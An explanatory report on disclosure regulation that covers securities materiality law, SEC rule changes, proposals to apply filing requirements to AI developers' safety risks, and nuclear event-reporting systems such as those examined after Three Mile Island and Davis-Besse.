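Economists have little evidence about how one company's disclosures affect others. A shoe company's accounts help investors value its competitors, but may also help a competitor copy its strategy. Leuz and Wysocki (2015) reviewed the research in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* and found that most studies measure effects on individual companies. Yet the economic case for a mandate rests largely on benefits to others, because a company can weigh its own costs and benefits without a law. Even for individual companies, causal evidence is scarce. New rules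 usually apply to everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group, and researchers struggle to separate the effects of better reporting from those of better business performance. Leuz and Wysocki conclude that economists are still far from being able to calculate whether the benefits of most disclosure rules exceed their costs.

### Professionals also miss things

In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen tested how well investors read company reports. Companies tend to copy most of last year's report into this year's, so a change in wording often means something has happened. The researchers used software to compare annual and quarterly reports filed between 1995 and 2014 with the same company's report from a year earlier. They then calculated the return from buying shares in companies whose reports had changed little and betting against those whose reports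 had changed a lot.

The most profitable version of this strategy earned 1.88 percent a month, or more than 22 percent a year, after adjustment for standard risks. Most changes were bad news, and changes to the discussion of risks or lawsuits were especially informative. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, but fell over the following months as the bad news reached investors in other ways.

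Trading costs would have reduced these returns, and the delay may have shrunk now that software for comparing documents is cheap. Still, professionals overlooked changes in free, public reports for months, even though they could have made money by noticing them early. An understaffed agency could easily do the same. One remedy is to require companies to mark what has changed since their last report.

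### Enron and the failure of the auditor

A false report that an auditor has approved does more damage than a report that is read late. Enron, a Texas energy company and one of the largest companies in the United States, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had sold assets to partnerships run by its own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. These deals let Enron report profits it had not earned and keep debts out of its accounts. The accounting rules allowed this only if outsiders had put enough of their own money into a partnership, and in some cases they had not. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million.

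Enron had filed its reports, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved its annual accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work, so an auditor who challenged the accounts risked losing more than the audit fee. Many analysts, some at banks that wanted Enron's business, still recommended the shares in autumn 2001, and the main credit-rating agencies rated Enron's debt as safe until four days before the bankruptcy.

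Enron's published reports did contain clues, including a footnote about deals with partnerships that a senior Enron officer managed. James Chanos, an investor who profits when share prices fall, found the footnotes impossible to follow and began betting against Enron in late 2000. Unlike the auditor and the banks, he had no business with Enron to lose.

In July 2002, after another huge accounting fraud, this time at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, which had until then largely policed themselves. It also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. Chief executives and chief financial officers must certify reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.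 Under Section 404, managers must assess the company's internal controls, which are its procedures for preventing errors and fraud in its accounts. At larger companies, an auditor must check that assessment.

The conflict of interest is smaller but remains, because the company still pays its auditor. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than a hundred studies of the law. They found signs that financial reporting had improved, but could not establish that the law was the cause or that its benefits exceeded its costs.

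### Staying private, and the AI developers

A company can avoid most of these duties by staying private. The duty to report generally applies only to companies that sell securities to the public, list their shares on an exchange, or have more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not "accredited investors". Accredited investors are mostly wealthy people and institutions. Companies can leave out employees who received shares as pay, and they count only "holders of record", the names on the company's own list. Shares that many customers hold through one broker generally appear under a single name, according to Ward and Smith's *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers*, so a company can have many more owners than the limit suggests. A private company doesn't have to report to the public, but it still may not lie to its shareholders. In 2018 the SEC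 charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with fraud.

Frontier AI developers have grown very large under these rules. Anthropic was worth $965 billion when it filed for a listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*), and until then securities law did not require it to publish its accounts. It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been public for years.

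OpenAI is still private. It sent the SEC draft listing documents in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but such drafts stay secret until shortly before a company begins marketing its shares. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, giving safety and alignment work as the reason (Stan, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, 2026). The public can therefore read Anthropic's audited accounts but not OpenAI's. No standard SEC form specifically requires either company to report the results of its models' safety tests.

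### Plans to require less

The number of companies listed in the United States fell from more than 8,000 in 1996 to roughly 4,000 in 2024. The SEC hopes to attract companies back by requiring less of them. On 5 May 2026 it proposed to let companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of three quarterly ones. President Trump had called for the change so that managers could concentrate on the long term. Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer (2026) note in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* that the United States required half-yearly reports from 1955 until it switched to quarterly ones in 1970, and that the European Union requires half-yearly reports now.

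Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, counted more than 170,000 original comment letters on the SEC's plan to cut company filings by 8 August and found that 99.5 percent opposed it, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The plan was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors thought the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

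A second proposal, from 19 May, would let many companies leave the discussion of risks out of their regular reports and skip the auditor's check of internal controls that Sarbanes-Oxley introduced. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its current form, wrote to the SEC that it would cover about 81 percent of the US companies in the agency's own analysis. On 13 November the SEC proposed reducing what companies must reveal about executive pay. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), that plan, like many of the agency's recent ones, is not final, and the existing rules still apply.

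Letting companies report half-yearly would probably affect the largest ones least. Cohen and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, expect many companies that choose half-yearly reporting to keep publishing quarterly results, at least at first, because investors want them and lenders often require them. They expect smaller companies to be more likely to stop.

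## When is an uncertain risk serious enough that it must be disclosed?

A company is usually the first to judge whether a fact is material. This is fairly easy after a factory burns down, because accountants can estimate the loss. It is much harder for an accident that has not happened and probably never will.

### What a reasonable investor would want to know

The legal definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). After National Industries bought 34 percent of TSC Industries, TSC's board agreed to sell National the whole business. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document shareholders received before voting on the sale left out facts about National's influence over TSC.

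A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this too broad, because managers who feared lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information. It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important when deciding how to vote. The fact need not be important enough to change the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available to shareholders. The document did not mention, for example, that National's president chaired TSC's board. But it did state that National owned 34 percent of the shares and had nominated five of the ten directors, so the Court refused to rule without a trial that the missing fact was material.

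In *Basic v. Levinson*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same definition to an event that was still uncertain. Basic had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold after the denials complained that they had received too little for their shares. Basic argued that merger talks are not material until the two sides agree on the price and structure of the deal, since many talks collapse before then. The Court rejected this cut-off and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude for the company.

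If a company's shares trade at $20 and a buyer may offer $30, a 10 percent chance of that offer is worth about $1 a share, or 5 percent of the price, so an investor would probably want to know about it. A 10 percent chance of a contract that would add 50 cents a share is worth only 5 cents, and few investors would care. Courts do not have to multiply probability by size like this, and the Supreme Court set no percentage above which a risk becomes material. To judge how likely a deal was, it looked to evidence such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. It accepted that a fixed cut-off would be easier for managers to follow, but thought that a rule based on any single fact would cover too much or too little.

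This flexibility suits merger talks, which come in many forms. It also requires managers and their lawyers to estimate the probability and magnitude of bad news they would often prefer not to announce.

### Silence and half-truths

A company that breaks a duty to disclose a material fact is not always liable to its investors. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company whose terminals stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency decided to cap the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5 percent by 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this fuel had declined, and its shares fell 41 percent. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that Macquarie's silence about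 the cap was fraud because SEC rules require companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their income.

The Court unanimously disagreed. Under the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that Moab relied on, investors can sue over a lie or a half-truth but not over a "pure omission". A chemical company makes a pure omission, for example, if it never mentions the condition of its storage tanks. It tells a half-truth if it says to investors that it inspects every tank each year but leaves out that a third failed.

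The SEC can still punish a company that omits something its rules require, and buyers can still sue if a registration statement omits required facts. But in its regular reports, a company is now less exposed to investor lawsuits if it says nothing about an awkward risk than if it describes the risk incompletely. This makes the SEC's willingness to enforce its rules more important for risks that outsiders cannot observe.

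### An accident that costs more than the company is worth

The investor's test has a more basic limitation when most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 billion in total, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares but no more, because the law does not normally make them pay a company's debts from their own pockets. If *p* is the annual probability of the accident, *D* the damage and *V* the value of the shares, then:

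expected loss to society = *p* × *D*

expected loss to shareholders = *p* × (*D* or *V*, whichever is smaller)

The table keeps the probability at 1 in 1,000 and the company's value at $10 billion, and changes only the damage.

| Damage if the accident happens | Society's expected loss per year | Shareholders' expected loss per year | Shareholders' expected loss as a share of the company's value |
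|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million | 0.01% |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $10 million | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million | 0.1% |

Once the damage exceeds $10 billion, shareholders' expected loss stops rising. For the $1 trillion accident, their expected loss is one-hundredth of society's. This assumes that the company pays for as much of the damage as it can, and shareholders would lose less if victims could not prove who was responsible.

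Managers might still have to disclose the risk. Under *Basic*, an event that would destroy the company has a very large magnitude, and some investors would want to know about any chance of losing everything. But many shares move by more than 0.1 percent on an ordinary day, so managers could also conclude in good faith that the risk was too small to report. If they borrowed a rule of thumb that accountants use for errors in a company's accounts, they would disclose the risk only once shareholders' expected loss reached 5 percent of the company's value. The annual chance of the accident would by then be 1 in 20, and society's expected loss would be $50 billion a year.

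Another problem is that investors have much less reason to care about an accident at a very large company, even if it harms victims just as much. An accident that did $1 billion of damage could wipe out a company worth $1 billion, but it would cost the shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion only 0.1 percent of their investment.

Some investors would also lose money from the damage an accident does outside the company responsible. A pension fund might own $100 million of that company's shares and $50 billion of shares in other companies. If the accident made the company's shares worthless, the fund would lose $100 million. If it also reduced the value of the fund's other shares by 1 percent, the fund would lose another $500 million. Whether a risk is material can therefore depend on whether the "reasonable investor" is thinking about one company or a whole portfolio.

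### The European test

The European Union uses a broader test, called double materiality, in its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022. A company must report on a matter if it could significantly affect the company's finances or if the company could significantly affect people or the environment. The company assesses a possible harm to others by the harm's likelihood and severity, which includes how many people it would affect and how hard it would be to repair. For harm to human rights, severity takes priority over likelihood.

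In the worked example, a company would have to consider the full $1 trillion of damage, even though its shareholders could lose only $10 billion. This corrects the understatement, but the company still estimates the probability itself. If it wrongly puts the chance of the accident at one in a billion, it may not disclose the risk under either test.

The EU has since exempted most of the companies it originally meant to cover. The directive was due to cover about 50,000 companies, including many with just over 250 employees. Under changes the European Parliament approved in December 2025, it will generally apply only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Legislators kept double materiality for the remaining companies. But a company with 900 employees is now exempt however much damage its product could do, because the size limits apply before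 anyone considers the risk.

### Cyberattacks and the four-day clock

Companies have to apply the investor's test quickly after a cyberattack. Since December 2023, US-listed companies have had to report material cyberattacks under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The report must describe the attack's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material effects. It is due four business days after the company decides that the attack is material, not after it discovers the attack.

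Suppose a company discovers an intruder in its network on Monday 2 March and decides on Friday 20 March that the attack is material. Its report is due on Thursday 26 March, 24 days after the discovery. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but may legitimately need weeks to find out what the intruder took. The US Attorney General can also postpone a report that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

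Some companies reported attacks before deciding whether they were material. In January 2024 Microsoft used Item 1.05 to report that Russian state-backed hackers had read some senior employees' emails. It said the attack had not had a material effect on its operations, but it had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to affect its finances. That May, Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, encouraged companies to report attacks they had not judged material under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for miscellaneous news. Investors could then assume that companies considered any attack reported under Item 1.05 to be material.

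*Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) classified filings by their content instead of their headings. It identified 309 filings about cyber incidents, some from before the rule, and only 48 used Item 1.05. Since the rule took effect, about two-thirds of such filings have used other headings, mostly Item 8.01.

Companies may be reporting many attacks that are minor. They may also be avoiding Item 1.05 because using it amounts to admitting that an attack was material, which could help investors who sue. The counts are consistent with both explanations, and they leave out every attack that a company judged immaterial and never reported. A regulator would have to examine a sample of these unreported attacks to find out whether companies were judging materiality honestly.

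Banks want the SEC to abolish the rule. In *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the securities-industry association SIFMA and four banking groups argue that the general rules already required companies to disclose material attacks. They also want to abolish Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. They say these descriptions have become so alike that investors learn little from them, while details such as the job titles of responsible officers may help an attacker impersonate someone. The banks would rather give operational details to their regulators in confidence.

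*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rule as a success. According to the paper, reports of attacks have become much more timely and comparable, and companies seem to be devoting more resources to security. The two accounts can be reconciled. SIFMA suggests that the descriptions have converged partly because companies adopted similar procedures in response to the rule. If those procedures stop attacks, the rule has been useful even though the descriptions are dull, but similar wording doesn't show whether the procedures are effective.

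The SEC has punished companies for describing cyberattacks misleadingly. In October 2024, four technology companies, all victims of hackers who had tampered with SolarWinds software, agreed to pay penalties of between $990,000 and $4 million. According to the SEC, Unisys, which paid the most, had described the risk of a break-in as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had already got in twice and taken gigabytes of data.

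The SEC's case against SolarWinds itself went badly. In October 2023 the agency sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had exaggerated how secure its systems were and played down known risks. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, including those about the company's first reports of the attack. The main surviving claim concerned a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, without a trial or a penalty.

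Item 1.05 and Item 106 were still in force when the banks wrote in April 2026. By then the SEC was reviewing Regulation S-K, which includes Item 106 and is the main list of what company reports must contain. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, the agency's chair, Paul Atkins, had asked the public how it could avoid making companies disclose immaterial information.

### The climate rule that never took effect

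The SEC's climate rule raised the question of whether a regulator should decide in advance that a subject deserves its own disclosures. The agency adopted the rule in March 2024 by three votes to two. Companies would have had to describe material climate risks, how they managed them and any material climate targets. Larger companies would also have had to report their material greenhouse gas emissions. Audited accounts would have shown certain costs of severe weather.

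Opponents sued almost immediately, and in April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule until the courts decided the case. After the change of administration, the agency voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule in court. That September the appeals court paused the case until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through its normal procedure or resumed its defence. On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the entire rule, according to the law firm Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). The public had until 3 August to comment. Computershare, a company that keeps shareholder records, still described the rescission as a proposal after that date, and Venable thought a final decision unlikely before late 2026 or early 2027.

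Supporters of the rule argued that it would give investors consistent information about material climate risks. Managers of public pension funds told the SEC that they cannot always get this information elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). Opponents objected that the rule singled out climate and used securities law to pursue environmental policy.

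The SEC now agrees with the opponents. It argues that Congress authorised it to require information that investors need to decide whether to invest in a company and how to vote its shares. It says it may not create a whole climate-reporting system just because some investors want the information to build portfolios or influence climate policy. It estimates that rescinding the climate rules would save companies about $4.9 billion a year. It adds that the general rules already require a company to disclose a climate risk that is material to its business, as SEC guidance from 2010 explains.

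The last argument is weaker than it seems, because a company that reports nothing about floods under the general rules may never have studied the risk. Requiring every company to answer a specific question reduces doubt about whether it has done so and makes the answers easier to compare. But many companies must then spend money on a question that hardly matters to them. A narrower rule for companies in the most exposed industries might have avoided much of that expense.

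Both sides still accept the investor's test, but they disagree mainly about who should apply it and whether it covers an investor's losses on other investments. In the worked example, the pension fund would care most about the $500 million it could lose on its other shares, but the SEC now wants disclosure to concentrate on the reporting company's financial prospects. If the SEC is right about its legal powers, it would need a new law from Congress before it could require companies to report harm to outsiders regardless of whether that harm affects investors.

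California's law SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, whether or not investors would consider the figures important. The first reports were due on 10 August 2026.

### Using securities filings to oversee AI

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to treat AI much as it treated cyberattacks. They propose adding a heading to Form 8-K for material AI incidents and a section to the annual report on how a company uses AI, who is responsible for it and what could go wrong. The SEC would first publish guidance on which AI events are material, and would prosecute companies that make false claims about their AI.

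This case rests partly on what companies report now. A set of 7,856 Form 8-K filings that mentioned AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025, mostly concerned business deals or financial results, and safety rarely came up. Of the filings a language model could read, it classified two-thirds as positive in tone. Amazon, the most frequent filer among the largest technology companies, had made only 14. Annual reports mention AI risks more often, but mostly in standard phrases.

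These figures show that companies rarely volunteer bad news about AI in current reports, but they do not measure how much bad news the companies had. A company may have had no AI incident that would matter to investors, and filings that mention AI are often about something else.

Companies would file the proposed incident report when an AI event meaningfully affected their operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. This threshold would work well for a lender whose AI model sets the wrong interest rates, or for a company that suddenly loses access to another company's model that its product depends on. In both cases, the losses fall on the company or its customers, and managers can estimate them fairly quickly.

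A disclosure test based on shareholders' losses would work much less well for a catastrophe that has not happened. Suppose an AI developer worth $900 billion learns that a safeguard is weaker than it had thought, and raises its estimate of the annual chance of a $10 trillion accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Society's expected loss rises from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Shareholders' expected loss rises from $90 million to $900 million, an increase of less than 0.1 percent of the company's value. No customer has complained and no service has failed, so the company would probably not have to file anything.

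Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies watch for changes in their safeguards and in how often users get around them, and have lawyers consider whether a report is due. The proposed guidance might bring the problem to somebody's attention, but the lawyers would still apply the investor's test, and in this case they could reasonably decide that it was not met.

Strauss and colleagues favor their trigger because it depends on business effects, which courts, boards and investors already understand, instead of "arbitrary technical thresholds". They are probably right for ordinary commercial failures. But for a catastrophic risk, a test result showing what a model can do may be the only warning before the damage, so a trigger that ignores it would require disclosure too late.

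The new reports would not cover OpenAI while it stays private. To cover such companies, Strauss and colleagues recommended counting every investor behind a pooled investment vehicle, which the rules generally treat as a single shareholder. They also suggested requiring companies to register after raising a set amount privately, such as $1 billion.

According to SIFMA, SEC Chairman Atkins declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risks, arguing that the general rules already cover whatever is material. Even if the SEC wanted to go further, it would base its requirements on what investors need to know. A report meant to protect the public needs a trigger that does not depend on the share price, such as the fixed lists of events that nuclear operators must report or the definitions of dangerous incidents in California's SB 53.

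## What did nuclear licensing and event reports reveal, and what did they miss?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses US reactors, gives operators a list of reportable events and a deadline for each, so they do not have to judge whether investors would care about a fault before reporting it. The NRC also learns a great deal about every plant before it runs, because a company must first show that the reactor will be safe.

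### The safety analysis report

Under the traditional procedure, a company submits a preliminary safety analysis report to the NRC to get permission to build a plant, and a final one to get an operating licence. Both reports describe the site, the design and how staff will run the plant, and analyse a set of possible accidents. For example, the company assumes that the largest cooling pipe breaks and calculates how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would get before emergency pumps refilled the reactor. The limit for conventional reactors is 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

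The company has to prove its case. NRC engineers check its assumptions, send written questions, do some of their own calculations and publish an evaluation. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives a separate opinion, and opponents of the plant can ask for a hearing.

The report remains useful once the plant is running, because it records what the NRC approved. Operators constantly replace equipment and rewrite procedures, and the agency could not review every change. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a federal regulation, requires the operator to compare each change with the current safety analysis report. The operator needs the NRC's approval in advance if the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction that the report covers. The same applies if the change could cause a new type of accident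 or a malfunction with a new result, affect the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material, or depart from an approved method of calculation.

For example, an operator might want to replace a valve that closes in 10 seconds with one that closes in 12. If the accident analysis assumed 15 seconds, the new valve would still be within what the NRC approved. If the analysis assumed 10, more radioactive steam might escape in an accident, and the operator would have to work out whether the increase was more than minimal.

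The operator makes this judgement itself. It must keep a written explanation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years, so the agency may not discover a mistake until long after the change, if at all.

### Reporting accidents that did not happen

The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* lists the events that operators must report by telephone. A written report usually follows under the eCFR's *Licensee event report system*. Companies that supply safety equipment must also report defects and failures to comply, under the eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*.

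| Report | Deadline | Examples of what triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone notice | 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency, or departs from the licence's operating limits to protect the public |
| Telephone notice | 4 hours | The reactor shuts down automatically while running, or emergency cooling water enters it |
| Telephone notice | 8 hours | A safety barrier is seriously degraded, or a fault could have stopped a safety system from working |
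| Written event report | 60 days after discovery | Most of the same events, and operation outside the licence's limits |
| Supplier's defect notice | 2 days after a senior officer learns of the defect, then 30 days for a written report | A faulty part that could create a substantial safety hazard |

Control-room staff can observe many of these events directly, such as a reactor shutdown. Other triggers, such as a "seriously" degraded barrier, require judgement.

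The list includes many near misses. If engineers find during a test that neither of a plant's two emergency diesel generators would have started, the operator must report it even though nobody needed the generators that day. If only one would have failed, this reporting rule does not apply, because the other could have supplied emergency power. The operator must still report the fault if it lasted longer than the licence allows.

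A written event report must explain what happened clearly enough for a nuclear specialist who doesn't know the plant to understand it. It gives the cause of each failure, any human error, the maker and model of each failed part, similar past events at the plant and what the operator will do to prevent a repeat. Engineers at other plants can then check whether they have the same part or follow the same procedure.

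Suppliers matter because one factory may sell the same faulty relay to a dozen plants. A supplier has 60 days to evaluate a suspected defect, and if it lacks the expertise, it must tell its customers within five working days. According to the NRC, an officer who knowingly fails to notify the agency faces a personal fine. The NRC estimates that the rule covers about 2,000 organisations. But the 60 days begin only when the supplier finishes the document that first identifies the problem, so a supplier that is slow to finish it can gain time.

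The NRC also stations resident inspectors, usually at least two, at each operating plant. They have offices on site, can enter without notice and can read internal records, including the plant's list of known problems. The agency moves them after some years to keep them from becoming too close to the company, a danger bank examiners also face.

### A warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

Most of these reporting rules were introduced after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An event in Ohio 18 months earlier had foreshadowed the accident.

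On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant on Lake Erie lost part of its normal water supply. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A misleading gauge made operators think the reactor had too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, and its fuel was unharmed.

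The NRC and the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, both investigated. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could well damage the fuel. Dunn wanted to send new instructions to every plant with this design, but another department worried that they might cause a different problem, and nobody settled the question. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months raising concerns about Davis-Besse inside the agency before he met two of its commissioners on 22 March 1979.

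Six days later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was running at 97 percent power. Operators again misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that such valves had already stuck open nine times at plants designed by Babcock & Wilcox.

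The agency and the designer had known about the danger, and individual engineers had understood it. But nobody was responsible for warning other plants about one plant's mishap, so operators at Three Mile Island never received the information they needed.

### How close did a plant come to an accident?

In 1978 a committee that reviewed the NRC's methods recommended that the agency analyse possible precursors of serious accidents as they appeared, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The NRC set up a programme to do this after Three Mile Island. Its analysts read the written event reports and estimate how close each serious event came to damaging the reactor's core.

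For a shutdown or a loss of power, they calculate the probability of core damage given what actually happened. They treat whatever failed as failed, but assume that equipment that worked had its usual chance of failing. For a hidden fault, they calculate how much it raised the risk while it lasted:

added risk = (annual risk with the fault − normal annual risk) × years the fault lasted

Suppose a plant's normal risk of core damage is 2 in 100,000 a year, and rises to 10 in 100,000 a year when a generator cannot run. If the generator cannot run for three months, the added risk is a quarter of the yearly increase of 8 in 100,000, or 2 in 100,000. The NRC calls a fault a precursor if it adds a risk of at least 1 in a million. It calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000.

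Operators submitted 165 event reports in 2024. Initial screening removed 141, and closer analysis of the other 24 identified nine accident precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). An inspection revealed a tenth, a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana for which the operator had filed no event report. The agency would have missed it if it had relied on event reports alone.

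A storm at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa shows how the analysis works. On 10 August 2020, the plant was running at 82 percent power when violent winds disturbed the electricity grid, and both of its emergency diesel generators started automatically. The plant then lost its outside power. A reactor needs power even after it shuts down because the fuel keeps producing heat, so the generators ran the cooling pumps until workers restored a line about a day later. Storm debris also clogged a strainer in the water system that cools the generators, and operators had to bypass the strainer.

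The core was unharmed, but Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, estimated the probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000, just below the level for a significant precursor. A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how the probability can be that high even when the equipment works. If each generator had a 1 in 20 chance of failing, both would fail 1 time in 400. If the remaining backups then failed 1 time in 3, the core would be damaged about 1 time in 1,200. The risk at a real plant could be higher if one cause, such as debris in the cooling water, can stop both generators.

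The NRC found no violations at Duane Arnold, according to its slides for *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, so an agency that studied only broken rules could have missed the event's importance. The slides also list a formal dissent from the NRC's early evaluation of the storm. The NRC uses such evaluations to decide how large an inspection to send. After the detailed analysis, staff held a public webinar and shared the lessons with other plants in a notice. They also concluded that the portable pumps and generators US plants acquired after the 2011 Fukushima accident greatly reduce the danger from such a storm (NRC).

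The estimates depend on models in which analysts have to guess how often tired operators make mistakes, and a model cannot include a type of failure that nobody has imagined. The number of precursors also depends on how they are defined. Hunter's 2025 report describes a transformer fire at Waterford with an estimated core-damage risk of 6 in a million, which did not count as a precursor because the threshold for shutdowns at that plant was 18 in a million. The numbers are therefore more useful for deciding which events deserve attention than for measuring exactly how safe a plant is.

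### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse had a much more dangerous problem 25 years after its stuck valve. In 2001 engineers at another plant found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. Water that leaks through the cracks leaves behind boric acid, which can eat into the steel lid. That August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors how they had inspected their tubes, and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them again by the end of the year.

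FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling shutdown, in spring 2002. It told the NRC that its earlier inspections had been adequate, although thick deposits of boric acid had kept workers from seeing much of the lid. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February.

In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through some six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. The NRC later estimated that the plant's combined faults had raised the risk of core damage over a year by about 6 in 1,000. When the NRC reviewed a later decade of events, this was still the most recent significant precursor.

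FirstEnergy paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. A false account had therefore weakened the case for an early shutdown, but the NRC already had grounds to act. The agency's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that it had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the company money. He also found that its managers had in effect required proof that the plant was dangerous, when the company should have had to prove it was safe.

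An operator has to report a seriously degraded barrier only once somebody has found it, so the list of reportable events did not help while the hole remained hidden. There were signs of a leak, including rust that kept clogging air filters inside the building, and inspectors knew about some of them without recognising what they meant. In 2003 the NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor lids, which required operators to look for damage as well as report it.

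### TEPCO's false records

In August 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator revealed that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) appeared to have falsified inspection and repair records in 29 cases since the 1980s. Many of the cases involved cracks in the steel structure around the reactor core. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

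Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric, had warned the Japanese government in 2000. Officials took two years to make the case public and gave his name to TEPCO. Naming him was likely to discourage other insiders from exposing false records, and the regulator depended on them to do so.

Japan's rules had also discouraged operators from reporting faults. They set no separate standard for ageing equipment, so an operator that reported even a harmless crack might face a long shutdown to restore the part to its original condition. Japan later adopted rules for judging which cracks a reactor could safely run with. The old rules do not excuse the fraud, but a company has less reason to hide a small fault if the regulator responds in proportion to the danger.

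TEPCO was again slow to share bad news before the Fukushima disaster, which the cracks did not cause. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could reach its Fukushima plant, well above the plant's defences. TEPCO gave the regulator this result on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

### Grades that only the industry sees

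After Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies realised that an accident at one plant could close all the others. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator of a US power reactor is a member. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other companies' plants to watch a crew at work. It then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

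INPO keeps these grades from the public but shares them with chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a poorly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. A better grade also lowers the premium at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own.

INPO defends this secrecy by arguing that engineers will show a fellow engineer weaknesses they would hide from a newspaper or a lawyer. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how peer pressure led executives to take safety more seriously. It probably helps that customers rarely choose electricity by a reactor's safety record, and that an accident at any plant would hurt all of the executives' companies.

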